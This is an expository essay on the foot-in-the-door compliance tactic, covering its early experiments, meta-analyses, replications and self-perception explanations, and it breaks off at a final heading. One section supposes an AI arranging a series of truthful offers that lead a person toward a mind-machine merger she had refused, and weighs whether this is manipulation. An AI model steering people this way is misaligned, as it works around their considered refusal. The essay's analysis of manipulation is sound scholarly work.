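# Foot-in-the-door tactics and manipulation in a series of honest offers

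## What the tactic is and how it was first tested

Foot-in-the-door is a tactic in which a requester makes a small request first and later makes a larger one, which is what they wanted from the start. Social psychologists call the small request the initial request and the larger one the target request. The compliance rate is the share of people asked who agree to the target request. To test the tactic, researchers compare the compliance rate of people who hear both requests with that of a control group, who hear only the target request. If the rate is higher among people who hear both, the initial request made a difference.

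The tactic also matters to philosophers who write about manipulation, which is roughly influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. Nobody forces the person to agree, and the requester need not lie. But if agreeing to one request makes a person more likely to agree to a later one, they may agree to the later one partly for reasons that have little to do with its merits. It is harder to judge whether this is manipulation when every request is an offer that benefits the person, and harder still when an AI arranges the offers and can predict far better than any human what people will accept.

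Dolinski (2016), in *Techniques of Social Influence*, places foot-in-the-door among the sequential techniques, in which a different request comes before the main one. In his example, a wife gets her husband to confirm that they are going to paint the hallway, then suggests that they could remodel the bathroom too, since there will be a mess anyway. Proverbs in several languages describe the same thing, such as the English warning about giving an inch and the German and Polish warnings about giving a finger.

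Foot-in-the-door is easily confused with two other tactics. In door-in-the-face, the requester makes a large request, is refused, and then asks for the smaller thing he wanted. Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues (1975) ran the classic test in *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, and a direct replication in 2021 found similar compliance rates. In low-ball, the terms of a single request get worse after the person agrees to it, as when a car dealer settles on a price and then finds extra charges.

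### Korea, and compliance under pressure

The American psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser named the tactic and reported the first experiments on it in *Compliance without pressure* (1966). They cited earlier cases in which others had supposedly used it, including wartime propaganda and the "brainwashing" of American prisoners in the Korean War.

The Korean War story fits the pattern closely as Global Dashboard's *Coercive persuasion* (2007) retells it. Chinese captors encouraged a prisoner to admit that America had faults, then to write and sign a list of them, and then to share his views in a discussion session or on the radio. Edgar Schein, a psychologist who interviewed returning prisoners in 1953, reported that most of the men collaborated at some point by doing things that seemed trivial to them.

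But small steps were only part of what Schein found. In *Brainwashing*, a review from around 1960, he put the death rate among the prisoners at more than 40 percent in the first six months of captivity. The Chinese gave extra food and medicine to men who cooperated and cut the rations of men who resisted. They threatened prisoners with death or with never going home, and occasionally staged mock executions. They also removed officers, recruited informers and held back mail, until a prisoner could hardly ask a friend whether to sign a petition.

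One practice in the camps does look like a foot in the door. Most men had to sign a long list of camp rules soon after they arrived. Months later, the commandant might accuse a man of a serious crime, such as spitting in a forbidden place, and tell him that he could avoid punishment by confessing in front of his company. But the second request came with a threat of punishment, so nobody can tell how much the earlier signature influenced him. *Communist attempts to elicit false confessions from Air Force prisoners of war* (1957) similarly lists "enforcing trivial demands" among eight coercive methods, alongside isolation, exhaustion and threats.

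The results were also less dramatic than the word "brainwashing" suggests. Estimates of how many captured Americans collaborated ran from 10 to 70 percent, depending on what counted as collaboration, and Schein found virtually no ideological conversion among the prisoners of war. He called the methods "not diabolical, new, or irresistible". In *Coercive Persuasion*, which Freedman and Fraser cite for the Korean example, he likewise concluded that the feared program was more of an intensive indoctrination. Korea is weak evidence for the tactic because the prisoners faced hunger and fear as well as the requests. The 1966 experiments kept the order of a small request followed by a large one, but removed the threats and rewards.

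### Experiment 1: the soap survey

For their first experiment, Freedman and Fraser chose housewives in Palo Alto, California, at random from the telephone directory. The target request was large. A caller from the "California Consumers' Group" asked the woman to let five or six men into her home for two hours to count and classify her household products.

The four groups, each of 36 women, differed in what came before that request. In the Performance group, the caller had phoned three days earlier to ask whether the woman would answer some questions about the soaps she used, and he asked them if she agreed. The Agree-Only group got the same first request, but the caller told those who agreed that he was only lining up respondents and would contact them if needed. In the Familiarization group, he described the organisation and its survey and asked for nothing. The control group got no first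 call.

Each group had 36 women. In the Performance group, 19 (52.8%) agreed to the household search, compared with 12 (33.3%) in the Agree-Only group, 10 (27.8%) in the Familiarization group and 8 (22.2%) in the control group.

The two middle groups address an obvious objection, that a woman might let the men in because she had heard of the organisation before and trusted it a little more, rather than because of the small request itself. Compared with the control group, only two more women agreed after merely hearing about the organisation, and four more agreed after they had only promised to answer questions. Dolinski concludes that having already gone along with an easier request raised compliance, and that earlier contact alone was not enough.

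That is a fair reading of the pattern, but the groups are small. The gap between the Performance group and the control group is about 31 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 52 points. The gap between answering the questions and only agreeing to answer them is a difference of seven women, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Women who answered the questions also spent longer talking to the caller than those in any other group, so the Familiarization call does not fully match their experience. The experiment gives decent evidence that the whole first call, request and questions together, raised compliance, but much weaker evidence about which part of the call was responsible.

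### Experiment 2: the lawn sign

In the first experiment, both calls came from the same organisation, so some bond with the caller could explain part of the result. The second, more famous experiment removed that possibility by having a different person make the second request two weeks later. He acted as though he had nothing to do with the first request, and he did not know which first request, if any, the household had received.

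This time the target request was to put up a very large, poorly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard for seven to ten days, where it would hide much of the house. The researchers went to every third or fourth home along blocks in different parts of Palo Alto, and the final analysis covers 105 women and 7 men. Two weeks before this request, the researchers had asked four groups either to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition to California's senators, in support of either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. This let Freedman and Fraser vary separately whether the small and large requests shared an issue and whether they shared a task.

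| Initial request | Issue | Task | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small safe-driving sign | Same | Same | 76.0% (19 of 25) |
| Safe-driving petition | Same | Different | 47.8% (11 of 23) |
| Small "Keep California Beautiful" sign | Different | Same | 47.6% (10 of 21) |
| "Keep California Beautiful" petition | Different | Different | 47.4% (9 of 19) |
| None (control group) | | | 16.7% (4 of 24) |

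The bottom rows are more surprising than the 76% that textbooks often repeat. Signing a petition about the beauty of California has very little to do with having a huge road-safety sign on one's lawn, and the second request came from a stranger two weeks later. Yet residents in that group agreed at nearly three times the rate of the control group. Freedman and Fraser guessed that the first request had changed how residents saw themselves, an idea that psychologists later developed as self-perception theory. Dolinski sensibly cautions that the requests may have been less different than they seem, since all of them asked for some effort for the common good.

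One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers assigned whole blocks to a condition, so everyone they approached on a block got the same initial request. Neighbours tend to have similar incomes, politics and attitudes toward their lawns, so 25 residents from a handful of blocks provide less information than 25 residents picked individually. This similarity probably can't explain the gap between 76% and 17%. It could much more easily explain the gap between 76% and 48%, which is the evidence that matching both issue and task helps.

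Freedman and Fraser acknowledged limits to their study. They thought their control conditions were peculiar. A bizarre request from a complete stranger may get an unusually low rate of agreement, and any improvement on a very low rate looks impressive. The causes were also uncontroversial, since hardly anyone in Palo Alto opposed safe driving, and the requesters appeared to come from non-profit groups. The results don't show what would happen if the requester were selling something, or wanted people to do something they had already decided against. The size of the effect is also in doubt. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski, 2020) reports much weaker results from repeating the original study in Poland and Ukraine.

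### Screening: sorting people without changing them

A first request can influence people, so that some who would have refused the target request now accept it. It can also screen them, which means sorting them without changing anyone's willingness to agree. People who agree to answer questions about soap are, on the whole, more obliging, less busy or more trusting than people who hang up, so they would have been more likely to agree to the large request anyway.

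Screening was clearly possible in the soap survey. Dolinski writes that the vast majority of the women agreed to answer the questions, but *The safe-driving sign study*, Macmillan Learning's close reading of the 1966 paper, quotes the original figure of about two thirds. The same passage in the 1966 paper reports that none of the women who refused the survey later agreed to the household search.

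Suppose, then, that the first call has no influence at all. Of 36 women, 24 say yes to the soap questions and 12 say no. Eight of the 36 were always going to agree to the household search, as in the control group, and all eight are among the 24 obliging ones. A researcher who drops the refusers and looks only at the women who said yes finds that 8 out of 24 agreed to the search, or 33%. The control group's rate is 22%. He reports that the tactic raised compliance by half, when in fact it did nothing whatever. (The Agree-Only group's 33.3% is a different number that happens to be the same: it is 12 women out of all 36.)

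The remedy is to include the women who refused the first request in the analysis. The control group also contains women who would have refused the soap survey, and they can't be identified because nobody asked them. Freedman and Fraser included the refusers in both experiments. Their 52.8% is 19 women out of everyone they approached with the first request, including the dozen or so who turned it down. Screening therefore cannot account for the gap between 52.8% and 22.2%.

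Because the Performance group's result includes the women who refused the first request, it understates the effect on those who agreed. If 24 women in the group agreed to the soap questions, and all 19 who accepted the search were among them, the compliance rate for those 24 was 79%. Comparing that with the control group's 22% would repeat the mistake above and give an effect of 57 points. A fairer comparison is with the 33% expected from equally obliging women who never got the first call, which gives an effect of about 46 points. Dividing the overall gap of 31 points by two thirds, the share who agreed, gives the same answer. This estimate assumes that the first call had no effect on the women who refused it.

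That assumption may be wrong. Roughly 24 women across the Performance and Agree-Only groups refused the first request. If they had been like the control group, about five of them would have agreed to the search, but none did. The data fit two explanations. These women may have been unwilling from the start, or refusing once may have made it easier for some of them to refuse again. In the second case, the requester lost a few women who would have agreed to the search if he had asked for it directly.

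Macmillan Learning points out that the paper on the lawn-sign study does not report how many residents agreed to the small sign or the petition, only that the four groups did not differ much, though some secondary accounts claim that nearly everyone agreed. It also asks whether the study illustrates foot-in-the-door at all, since the tactic is supposed to depend on a yes to the first request. The study shows that making a small request raised agreement to a large one, but not whether residents had to agree to the small request or only be asked.

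A salesman may not care whether a small first request changes customers' minds or only screens for those already willing to buy, since screening alone saves him time. But the difference matters a great deal in judging whether he manipulated them. A customer who would have bought the thing anyway has much less to complain about than one who bought it because of a small favour she did the week before.

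### The refused merger

Suppose a person has considered a deep merger of mind and machine, in which much of her thinking would run on hardware joined to her brain. She understood the proposal, nobody rushed her, and she refused because she does not want it.

Some time later an AI offers her help with her sleep. It truthfully describes the treatment, including its risks and likely benefits, and she accepts and sleeps better. Then it offers memory support, again truthfully, and this helps her recall names and things she has read. The next offer is an implant that supports her memory better and that surgeons can remove whenever she likes. All of these are enhancements, meaning changes to body or mind that aim to raise her capacities above her healthy baseline. Once the implant is working well, the AI offers the merger she had turned down, which is now one more step from where she is rather than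 a leap from ordinary life. The merger is the endpoint, meaning the last state in the series.

The case follows the foot-in-the-door pattern, with small requests leading up to a large one. It differs from door-in-the-face, which also involves an early refusal, because the smaller offers made after her refusal still lead up to the large one. In door-in-the-face, the requester gives up the large request and settles for something smaller.

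It also differs from anything that Freedman and Fraser tested. The women in Palo Alto did favours for a stranger for nothing in return, while this person gains something real each time she says yes. She also hears four requests rather than two. As far as anyone knows, none of the women had already considered and rejected the household search. The screening problem also returns in a new form, because people change their minds about technology without anyone steering them. If she eventually accepts the merger, that alone does not show that the order of the offers led her to it. Testing this would require a comparison with people who had refused just as firmly and later received the merger as a single offer, with every stage described at the start.

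## How large the effect is and whether it replicates

Freedman and Fraser found very large effects in small groups of people. Psychologists have tested the tactic many times since, and several have pooled the results in meta-analyses. The average effect is well below what Freedman and Fraser found. A first request seems to raise compliance by about 10 percentage points. A direct replication of the original study found a significant effect in only one of its four tests.

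### The average effect

Meta-analysts often report effects as a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. Here r measures how closely receiving a first request goes together with agreeing to the target request. An r of 0 means that the first request made no difference, and an r of 1 means that everyone who received it agreed and everyone in the control group refused. If the two groups are about the same size and between 30 and 70 percent of people agree overall, r is close to the gap between the two groups' compliance rates, so an r of .14 means a gap of 13 or 14 percentage points.

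Three meta-analyses from the 1980s (Beaman and colleagues, 1983; Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984; Fern, Monroe and Avila, 1986) gave estimates of r from .09 to .17. If about a third of people agree overall, that is a difference of roughly 9 to 16 percentage points in agreement between people who first got a small request and people who didn't. The highest estimate comes from Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon's *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, which describes the effect as small "even under optimal conditions", one of which is that the request serves a good cause.

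In another review of the research, *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, Burger (1999) pooled the participants from earlier experiments. In the experiments where people carried out the first request, 41.5% of 4,264 people agreed to the target request, compared with 28.3% of 4,092 people in the control groups, a difference of 13.2 percentage points (r = .14). The same calculation gives an r of about .32 for the 1966 soap survey and about .59 for the most effective condition of the lawn-sign experiment.

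Whether an r of .14 counts as small depends on the purpose. Squaring it shows that only 2 percent of the variation in people's answers is associated with the first request. Whether a person agrees depends far more on who she is, how busy she is and what the request is. But an increase of 13 percentage points also means one extra yes for every seven or eight people asked, which would be useful to a charity with a long list of telephone numbers.

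Out of every 100 people who received both requests, 41 or 42 agreed to the target request, and about 28 of them would have agreed to it alone. So the first request made no difference to about two thirds of the people who agreed. This assumes that it put nobody off. If it did put some people off, it must have won over a few more to make up for them. The data don't show which people it won over. A woman who agrees to a large request after a small one would probably have agreed anyway, but neither she nor the requester can be sure.

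### How Burger reached his total

Burger also reports an "odds ratio" of 1.47, but this is the ratio of the two compliance rates, 41.5% divided by 28.3%. Odds are the number of people who agree divided by the number who refuse, which comes to 0.71 after a first request and 0.39 without one, so the true odds ratio is about 1.80. A researcher who took 1.47 for an odds ratio and applied it to a control rate of 28.3% would expect 36.7% of people to agree after a first request, rather than 41.5%, and would underestimate the effect by more than a third.

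A more serious problem is that Burger added up the raw counts from all the experiments and compared the totals, which can show an effect where there is none. Suppose that 60% of people in one experiment and 20% in another agree whether or not they get a first request, so the tactic does nothing in either. If the first experiment has 300 people who got a first request and 100 controls, and the second has 100 and 300, the combined agreement rates are 50% for people who got a first request and 30% for controls. The 20-point gap appears only because most of the people who got a first request were in the experiment where everyone was more likely to agree. The usual remedy is to calculate the effect within each experiment and then average the results, giving more weight to the experiments that provide more information.

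One study in Burger's data had 836 people in the control group and only 98 who received a first request. It supplied a fifth of all his controls but about 2% of those who received a first request. Without it, the compliance rates are about 40.9% and 29.8%.

| | All the studies | Without the lopsided study |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed after a first request | 41.5% | 40.9% |
| Agreed in the control group | 28.3% | 29.8% |
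| Gap | 13.2 points | 11.1 points |
| Ratio of the rates | 1.47 | 1.37 |
| Odds ratio | 1.80 | 1.63 |
| r | .14 | .11 to .12 |

These totals imply that roughly two thirds of the 98 people in that study's foot-in-the-door group agreed, against 22 or 23 percent of its controls. That is a large effect, and an analyst would have no reason to exclude the study, but the raw totals give it too much weight. Its 934 people provide about as much information about the effect as an evenly split study of 350 would, because the small group limits how precise the comparison can be. Yet all 836 of its unusually reluctant controls count in full in the totals, lowering the overall control rate by one and a half percentage points.

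With more than 8,000 people, chance alone would move the 13.2-point gap by only about 2 points in either direction. Removing one study also moves it by about 2 points. The effect remains, so this flaw does not make it an artefact, but the method is not precise enough to justify reporting r to two decimal places.

Burger also left out unpublished work. This has some merit, because unpublished studies are hard to find and nobody has refereed them. But studies that find an effect are easier to publish, and they tend to overstate it. Suppose a first request really raises compliance from 28% to 34%, and researchers test it with 40 people in each group. With groups that small, a gap has to reach about 20 points to be statistically significant. If journals accept only significant results, every published experiment will show an effect more than three times the true one, and so will their average.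 Journals are not that strict, and several have printed null results on this tactic. Even so, leaving out unpublished studies makes the estimate more likely to be too high than too low.

Most of the statistical methods that researchers now use to correct for this bias appeared after 1999, later than all four foot-in-the-door totals above.

The 41.5% comes only from experiments where people carried out the first request, rather than just agreeing to it. Burger also excluded requests that would benefit the person asked. Any experiment that dropped the people who refused the first request would also add screening error to the average.

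11 points is a better guess than 13 for the average effect, and the true average could easily be below 11. It is unlikely to be zero, because four reviews with different methods all found a positive effect.

### The direct replication

A direct replication tries to repeat one experiment as exactly as possible, whereas a meta-analysis averages experiments that differ in many ways. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski directly replicated the original foot-in-the-door procedure in Poland and Ukraine, in 2003 and again in 2013. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that the tactic worked in Ukraine in 2003 but not in Poland, and that by 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Compliance had also fallen over the ten years. According to the paper, nobody has since obtained an effect as large as the one Freedman and Fraser reported.

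One significant result and three nonsignificant ones don't show that the tactic used to work and has stopped working, because an experiment can easily miss a real effect of average size. Suppose the true compliance rates are Burger's 41.5% and 28.3%. An experiment then needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. With 100 in each group, the chance is about 50%. With 36, as in the soap survey, it is about 20%.

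| People in each group | Chance of a significant result if the true rates are 41.5% and 28.3% |
|---|---|
| 36 | about 21% |
| 100 | about 50% |
| 200 | about 80% |

With 100 people in each group, each test would therefore have about an even chance of reaching significance, and four such tests would give at most one significant result nearly a third of the time. A constant effect of ordinary size could quite easily produce the pattern from Poland and Ukraine if the groups were that size. For the same reason, a significant result in one country and a non-significant one in the other does not show that Ukrainians and Poles differed. Showing that would require comparing the two effects directly.

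The replication is much stronger evidence against the original effect size. If the true rates were the 53% and 22% of the soap survey, even a test with groups of 36 would detect the difference more than 75% of the time, so three misses in four tests would be very unlikely.

Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski attribute their results to the procedure's high ecological validity, meaning its close resemblance to everyday life. Presumably, many people have by now met a caller who opens with a harmless survey and then asks for something more, and they have learned to refuse. This would fit the order of events if such callers reached Poland before Ukraine. The explanation can be tested, because if it is right, the tactic should still work on people who have never met it, or in a form they don't recognise.

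But the fall in compliance could explain the results in a more mundane way. If people have become less willing to do large favours for strangers, for whatever reason, the effect of any tactic is harder to detect. Imagine that only 5% of a control group agrees, and that a small first request doubles this to 10%. Proportionally, that is a larger effect than in Burger's total, where the tactic raises compliance by less than half. But a researcher would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An experiment with 100 in each group would usually miss it, and the tactic would seem to have stopped working.

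A large preregistered replication, in which researchers publish their methods and planned analysis before collecting data, would settle the matter. Psychologists do not seem to have run one for foot-in-the-door, but they have for a related idea, that people change their opinions to match what they have done. In the induced-compliance procedure, researchers get people to write an essay against their own views and then measure whether those views have shifted. *A multilab replication of the induced compliance paradigm* (2024), which tested this in many laboratories, casts doubt on whether the procedure provides robust evidence for cognitive dissonance, the theory it made famous. Foot-in-the-door does not depend on that theory, so the result does not weaken the evidence for it, but it does show that a classic finding can look secure for decades and then do badly in a large test.

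### Null results from the start

Some failures to find the effect predate the meta-analyses. Foss and Dempsey tested the tactic on blood donation in 1979 and found that small requests did not lead more people to give blood. They called this "a limiting case" in their title. Giving blood is more frightening than putting up a sign and is done to one's own body, so a person may think harder about it and be less swayed by an earlier small request. If so, the lawn-sign results may be a poor guide to decisions about surgery. But a single null result can't establish this, and fear of needles might equally explain the result.

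Reingen and Kernan (1979), in *More Evidence on Interpersonal Yielding*, tested foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face on a commercial request for information. Foot-in-the-door did better than door-in-the-face, but contrary to their expectations, people's actual compliance did not differ significantly from that of the controls. This agrees with Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon's finding that the request has to serve a good cause for the tactic to work.

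By 1983 the results were mixed. In *Information availability as a determinant of multiple request effectiveness*, Tybout, Sternthal and Calder (1983) started from the observation that such techniques "may enhance, undermine, or have no effect on compliance". They proposed that the outcome depends on what information comes easily to mind when a person hears the second request, and ran four experiments that supported the idea. Burger gives a broader explanation. He lists six processes that a first request can set off, some making people more likely to agree and others less, and argues that their combination explains the successes, failures and reversals.

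This account may well be right, but it is hard to test against existing results, because a reviewer can use six processes that pull in different directions to explain almost any outcome. It becomes convincing only when researchers can use it to predict which experiments will fail.

The reversals also make the average a poor guide to any particular pair of requests. The evidence suggests that the r of .14 combines versions of the tactic that add, say, 30 points with others that add nothing or reduce compliance, rather than reflecting a gain of about 13 points from every version.

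### The doubts about Guéguen's data

Much of the later research on compliance comes from Nicolas Guéguen, a marketing professor at the Université de Bretagne-Sud in France. In a post written with Nick Brown, Heathers (2017) noted that Guéguen regularly published ten or more empirical papers a year as sole author, and 20 in 2015. Many reported extensive fieldwork, sometimes with thousands of participants. Heathers and Brown had examined ten of the papers and found methods and results they thought implausible.

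Two of his papers on foot-in-the-door came under investigation soon afterwards. The editors of the *International Review of Social Psychology* asked the psychologist Hans IJzerman to examine six papers Guéguen had published in their journal. IJzerman appointed four independent methodologists to check the statistics and separately looked for physical evidence that the studies had taken place. Darnon and Klein (2019) report in *Expression of Concern Regarding Six Articles by Dr. Nicolas Guéguen* that the investigation found errors in all six.

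One of the two foot-in-the-door papers, from 2006, combined the tactic with a statement about the person's freedom. Its errors were serious enough that its findings may be unreliable, and IJzerman recommended a statement of concern. The other, from 2003, tested the tactic by e-mail and on a website. IJzerman recommended a published correction for it, which Guéguen did not supply. IJzerman also recommended retracting two papers on other subjects, about which the report raised suspicions of misconduct.

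The editors had promised to follow his recommendations but did not. They retracted nothing and expressed concern about five of the six papers, including the e-mail and website study. Their main reason was that the papers were old and standards had since changed, although Darnon and Klein also wrote that Guéguen's reply did not dispel most of the concerns. Two of Guéguen's co-authors on the e-mail study, Céline Jacob and Patrick Legohérel, disagreed with the notice. Alexandre Pascual, a co-author on other papers, answered the investigators' questions, wrote a correction and accepted what the editors said.

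Guéguen's university cleared him of wrongdoing in 2019, but journals have continued to act against his work. According to Retraction Watch's *Bust size and hitchhiking author to earn four more expressions of concern* (2024), the editor of *Social Influence* had significant concerns about four of his papers and could not finish investigating because Guéguen did not respond. Three were about courtship, and the fourth was about asking for money while holding a few coins, which he called the foot-in-the-hand technique.

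The journal *Perceptual and Motor Skills* retracted five of Guéguen's papers in February 2025, two of them on whether touching people makes them more compliant. Retraction Watch's *Five studies from “Bust Size and Hitchhiking” author retracted* (2025) gives reasons including implausible methods, implausible or wrongly analysed data, and a lack of ethics approval. Brown told the site that the problem affects dozens of Guéguen's papers, "perhaps even a hundred or more".

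Recent papers have problems too. In *A blast from the past* (2024), Brown examined a 2024 article by Guéguen and three co-authors. Children in the study gave ratings in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and for two of the questions Brown could find no set of 25 such ratings that would produce the average and spread in the article. This could be a typing mistake, but critics have been finding similar mistakes in Guéguen's work for years.

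None of this changes the estimated average effect, because the papers these notices cover date from 2002 or later, too late for Burger's 1999 review or the three reviews before it. The doubts apply to newer evidence, particularly three pieces of it.

The first is a 2005 meta-analysis by Pascual and Guéguen that compares foot-in-the-door with door-in-the-face. A meta-analysis doesn't require new fieldwork, so doubts about whether Guéguen's students really carried out his street experiments don't apply to it directly. Anyone can check its figures against the experiments it combines. Until somebody does, it would be unwise to rely on it for any claim that other reviews don't also support.

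Doubts about the online donation study matter more. In *Fund-Raising on the Web*, Gueguen and Jacob (2001) invited 1,008 people from e-mail lists to visit a humanitarian organisation's website. Some visitors saw a petition and then a request for money, while others saw only the request. The petition raised compliance. Nobody spoke to the visitors, and the tactic consisted entirely of the order of the web pages, so the study is more relevant to offers arranged by a machine than the doorstep experiments in Palo Alto are. None of the notices described above covers it, but it shares two authors and a method with the 2003 study that the editors did flag, so it would need an independent replication before it could count as strong evidence.

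Guéguen also supplied some of the evidence about requests that do not serve a good cause. In *Foot-in-the-Door Technique Using a Courtship Request* (Guéguen, Marchand and colleagues, 2008), a young man approached 360 women in the street and asked them to have a drink with him, sometimes after first asking for directions. The study resembles the courtship experiments that *Social Influence* flagged in 2024, and it deserves the same caution.

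### Door-in-the-face for comparison

Door-in-the-face is a useful comparison because psychologists have studied it in much the same way for almost as long. Its average effect is about the same size. In the 1984 meta-analysis, r was .15 for door-in-the-face and .17 for foot-in-the-door.

Later reviews of door-in-the-face separate verbal compliance, which is agreeing to do something, from behavioural compliance, which is doing it. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) found a clear effect on verbal compliance and no significant effect on behaviour. Feeley's *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) included more experiments and found a significant effect on both, though the effect on behaviour was only a little over half as large as the verbal effect.

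| Review of door-in-the-face | Verbal compliance | Behavioural compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | r = .126 (78 comparisons) | r = .052, not significant (39 comparisons) |
| 2025 | r = .14 (89 comparisons) | r = .08 (53 comparisons) |

If about a third of people agree overall, an r of .14 corresponds to a gap of 13 percentage points and an r of .08 to a gap of about 8. Evidently, some of the people the tactic persuades to agree do not follow through. Foot-in-the-door may well have the same weakness. The headline figures from 1966 count people who agreed to the household search or the sign, and people who agree on the telephone or at the door don't have to do anything until the men arrive.

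The two tactics differ more in how well they have replicated. Door-in-the-face held up when Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated the 1975 experiment on another continent. People who had turned down an extreme request were more likely to accept a smaller one than people who heard only the smaller request or people who had first heard a different request of about the same size as the smaller one. The last comparison shows that hearing two requests in a row is not enough to produce the effect.

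This success makes it harder to explain the Polish and Ukrainian results by the age of the original research, or by modern Europeans being generally unwilling to do things for strangers. But each tactic has had only one such replication, and the two used different requests in different countries and years. Door-in-the-face has the better record so far, though on very little evidence.

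## Learning who one is from a small yes

Freedman and Fraser's guess about the lawn signs was that someone who grants a small favour may start to see himself as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing". The psychologist Daryl Bem published a similar but more general theory, called self-perception theory, in 1967 and expanded it in 1972. It holds that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. Dolinski (2009), in *People in a freezer*, writes that psychologists use this explanation for foot-in-the-door more often than any other, but thinks it is probably wrong.

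Bem thought that people often have no direct view of their own attitudes. In one of his examples, somebody asks a man whether he likes brown bread, and he answers that he must, because he is always eating it. He works out his own taste in the same way that his wife would. For foot-in-the-door, the theory has four steps:

1. A woman does a small favour for a stranger, knowing that she could refuse.
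2. She finds no outside cause for what she did. Nobody paid her or threatened her.
3. She concludes that the cause lies in her, and that she is a helpful person or cares about the issue.
4. Someone later asks for a larger favour, and she agrees because that is what such a person would do.

Bem added that people rely on their behaviour in this way only when their feelings are weak or unclear. A man who has hated brown bread since childhood won't decide that he likes it because he once ate a slice to be polite. The women in Palo Alto probably had no settled view about letting strangers count their soap, so the theory could apply to them.

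### Predictions and results

The theory predicts that a first request will work better if it involves the person more, because she then has more behaviour to explain. Doing the favour should work better than only promising it. Payment should weaken the effect, since it gives her an outside reason for agreeing. Telling her that she is helpful should strengthen it, since the requester has then drawn the conclusion for her. If she refuses the first request, she should see herself as someone who doesn't do such things, and refuse more often later.

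Burger's 1999 review has compliance rates that bear on three of these predictions.

| What differed | Higher rate predicted | Lower rate predicted | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involvement | 44.0% (involving first request) | 35.8% (uninvolving first request) | 27.9% |
| Label | 57.6% (requester called them helpful) | 45.7% (no label) | 24.4% |
| Payment | 50.0% (unpaid) | 38.3% (paid) | |

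All three differences are in the predicted direction and range from 8 to 12 percentage points. The involvement result is probably the least reliable. A researcher can easily vary payment within one experiment, but involving and uninvolving first requests are more likely to come from different experiments, which also differ in who made the request and what it was for.

Burger also found lower compliance among people who had refused a large first request. Snyder and Cunningham had tested this directly in 1975. They made a small first request to some people and a request so large that most refused to others. When a different person later made a medium-sized request, people who had received the small request agreed more often than the control group, and people who had received the large one agreed less often. A refusal has the opposite effect in the door-in-the-face tactic, where the same requester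 immediately makes a smaller request that looks like a concession.

An outside cause can be a social norm as well as money. Dolinski describes a 1982 experiment by DeJong and Musilli in which the first request came from a disabled person. Almost everyone thinks they should help in that situation, so people didn't need to attribute their help to their own character, and the tactic became less effective. The same reasoning fits the Korean prison camps. Men who signed statements out of hunger or fear had an obvious outside cause, so the theory predicts that few would change their beliefs, as Schein found.

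Labels can increase or decrease later giving. *Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity* (Kraut, 1973) reported a field experiment in which some people who gave to a charity were told they were charitable, and some who refused were told they were uncharitable. When a canvasser for a second charity came later, the labeled donors gave more than other donors, and the labeled refusers gave less than other refusers. The theory predicts this, but the labeled refusers might also have given less because the insult put them off charities.

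There is less support for the predictions about how much a person does. *Self-Inference and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique*, a 1990 field experiment, varied the size of the first request and whether people carried it out or only agreed to it. Neither affected their attitudes or whether they agreed to the second request. People may still infer something about themselves from saying yes, but this experiment suggests that how much they then do doesn't matter.

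### Does a changed self-image explain the second yes?

Payment and labels could affect compliance for reasons other than self-image. Someone who got a dollar for a signature may expect more for a whole afternoon, and someone who has heard a compliment may be in a good mood. To test the theory properly, researchers have to measure self-image after the first request and check whether it predicts the answer to the second.

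Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, did this with some success. Each participant came to fill in questionnaires alongside a secret accomplice of the researchers. While the experimenter was out of the room, the accomplice asked the participant to sign a petition about homelessness. Some participants got a dollar for signing, some heard that they were helpful people, and some got neither. Participants then answered questions about how altruistic they were. Two days later, a different experimenter telephoned to ask for help with a food drive.

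Macmillan's *Compliance*, a textbook chapter, gives the rates as 51% for people who had simply signed and 32% for the control group. People who got the dollar were no more willing than the controls. The dollar went with lower self-ratings of altruism, and the label with higher ones. Burger and Caldwell's statistical analysis suggested that the change in self-image accounted for the change in compliance, but it can't rule out that something else, such as good mood, raised both. Still, Dolinski knew of no other experiment that had shown every step from the small request to self-image to compliance.

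Gorassini and Olson (1995) had looked for the same chain in two experiments and failed to find it. They did change how helpful participants rated themselves. These ratings rose when the small favour won social approval and, in the second experiment, fell when participants learned that everyone else was doing the favour too. But the changed ratings did not predict who agreed to the large request. Women had rated themselves higher on helpfulness than men had before the experiment began, and this earlier difference did predict compliance. Perhaps a slight recent change in self-image does not guide decisions the way a long-held self-image does, although women may have agreed more often for some other reason.

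In *A health fundraising experiment using the "foot-in-the-door" technique*, Comello, Myrick and Raphiou (2016) found a similar gap between self-image and action during a real appeal for a cancer-awareness organisation. The small request made people think of themselves as supporters of the cause, but donations rose only among those who worried more and did not have a strong preference for consistency. An effect confined to one subgroup may well be chance. Still, the result is another sign that a new self-image often fails to change what people do.

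The effect may also depend on how clear a picture people have of themselves. Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, asked some undergraduates to sign a letter urging the president to help the homeless, and a few days later telephoned to ask for help with a food drive. Signing the letter raised agreement among students with a clear self-concept and lowered it among those with an unclear one. A second study found the same pattern with different requests and another charity, and in a third, changes in self-rated helpfulness also followed this pattern.

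Burger and Guadagno see this as support for self-perception, and it may explain why results across experiments are mixed. But it fits poorly with Bem's condition. People who are unsure what they are like should learn the most from observing their own behavior, but here they moved in the opposite direction. The researchers also could not assign people a clear self-concept, so the difference may come from a related trait, such as confidence.

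There is good evidence that a small act or a label can change how people describe themselves, but much less evidence that this change makes them agree to the second request. Gamian-Wilk (2017), in *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, still defends self-perception as one mechanism, but argues that there may be two foot-in-the-door strategies that work in different ways.

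### Ten requests a day

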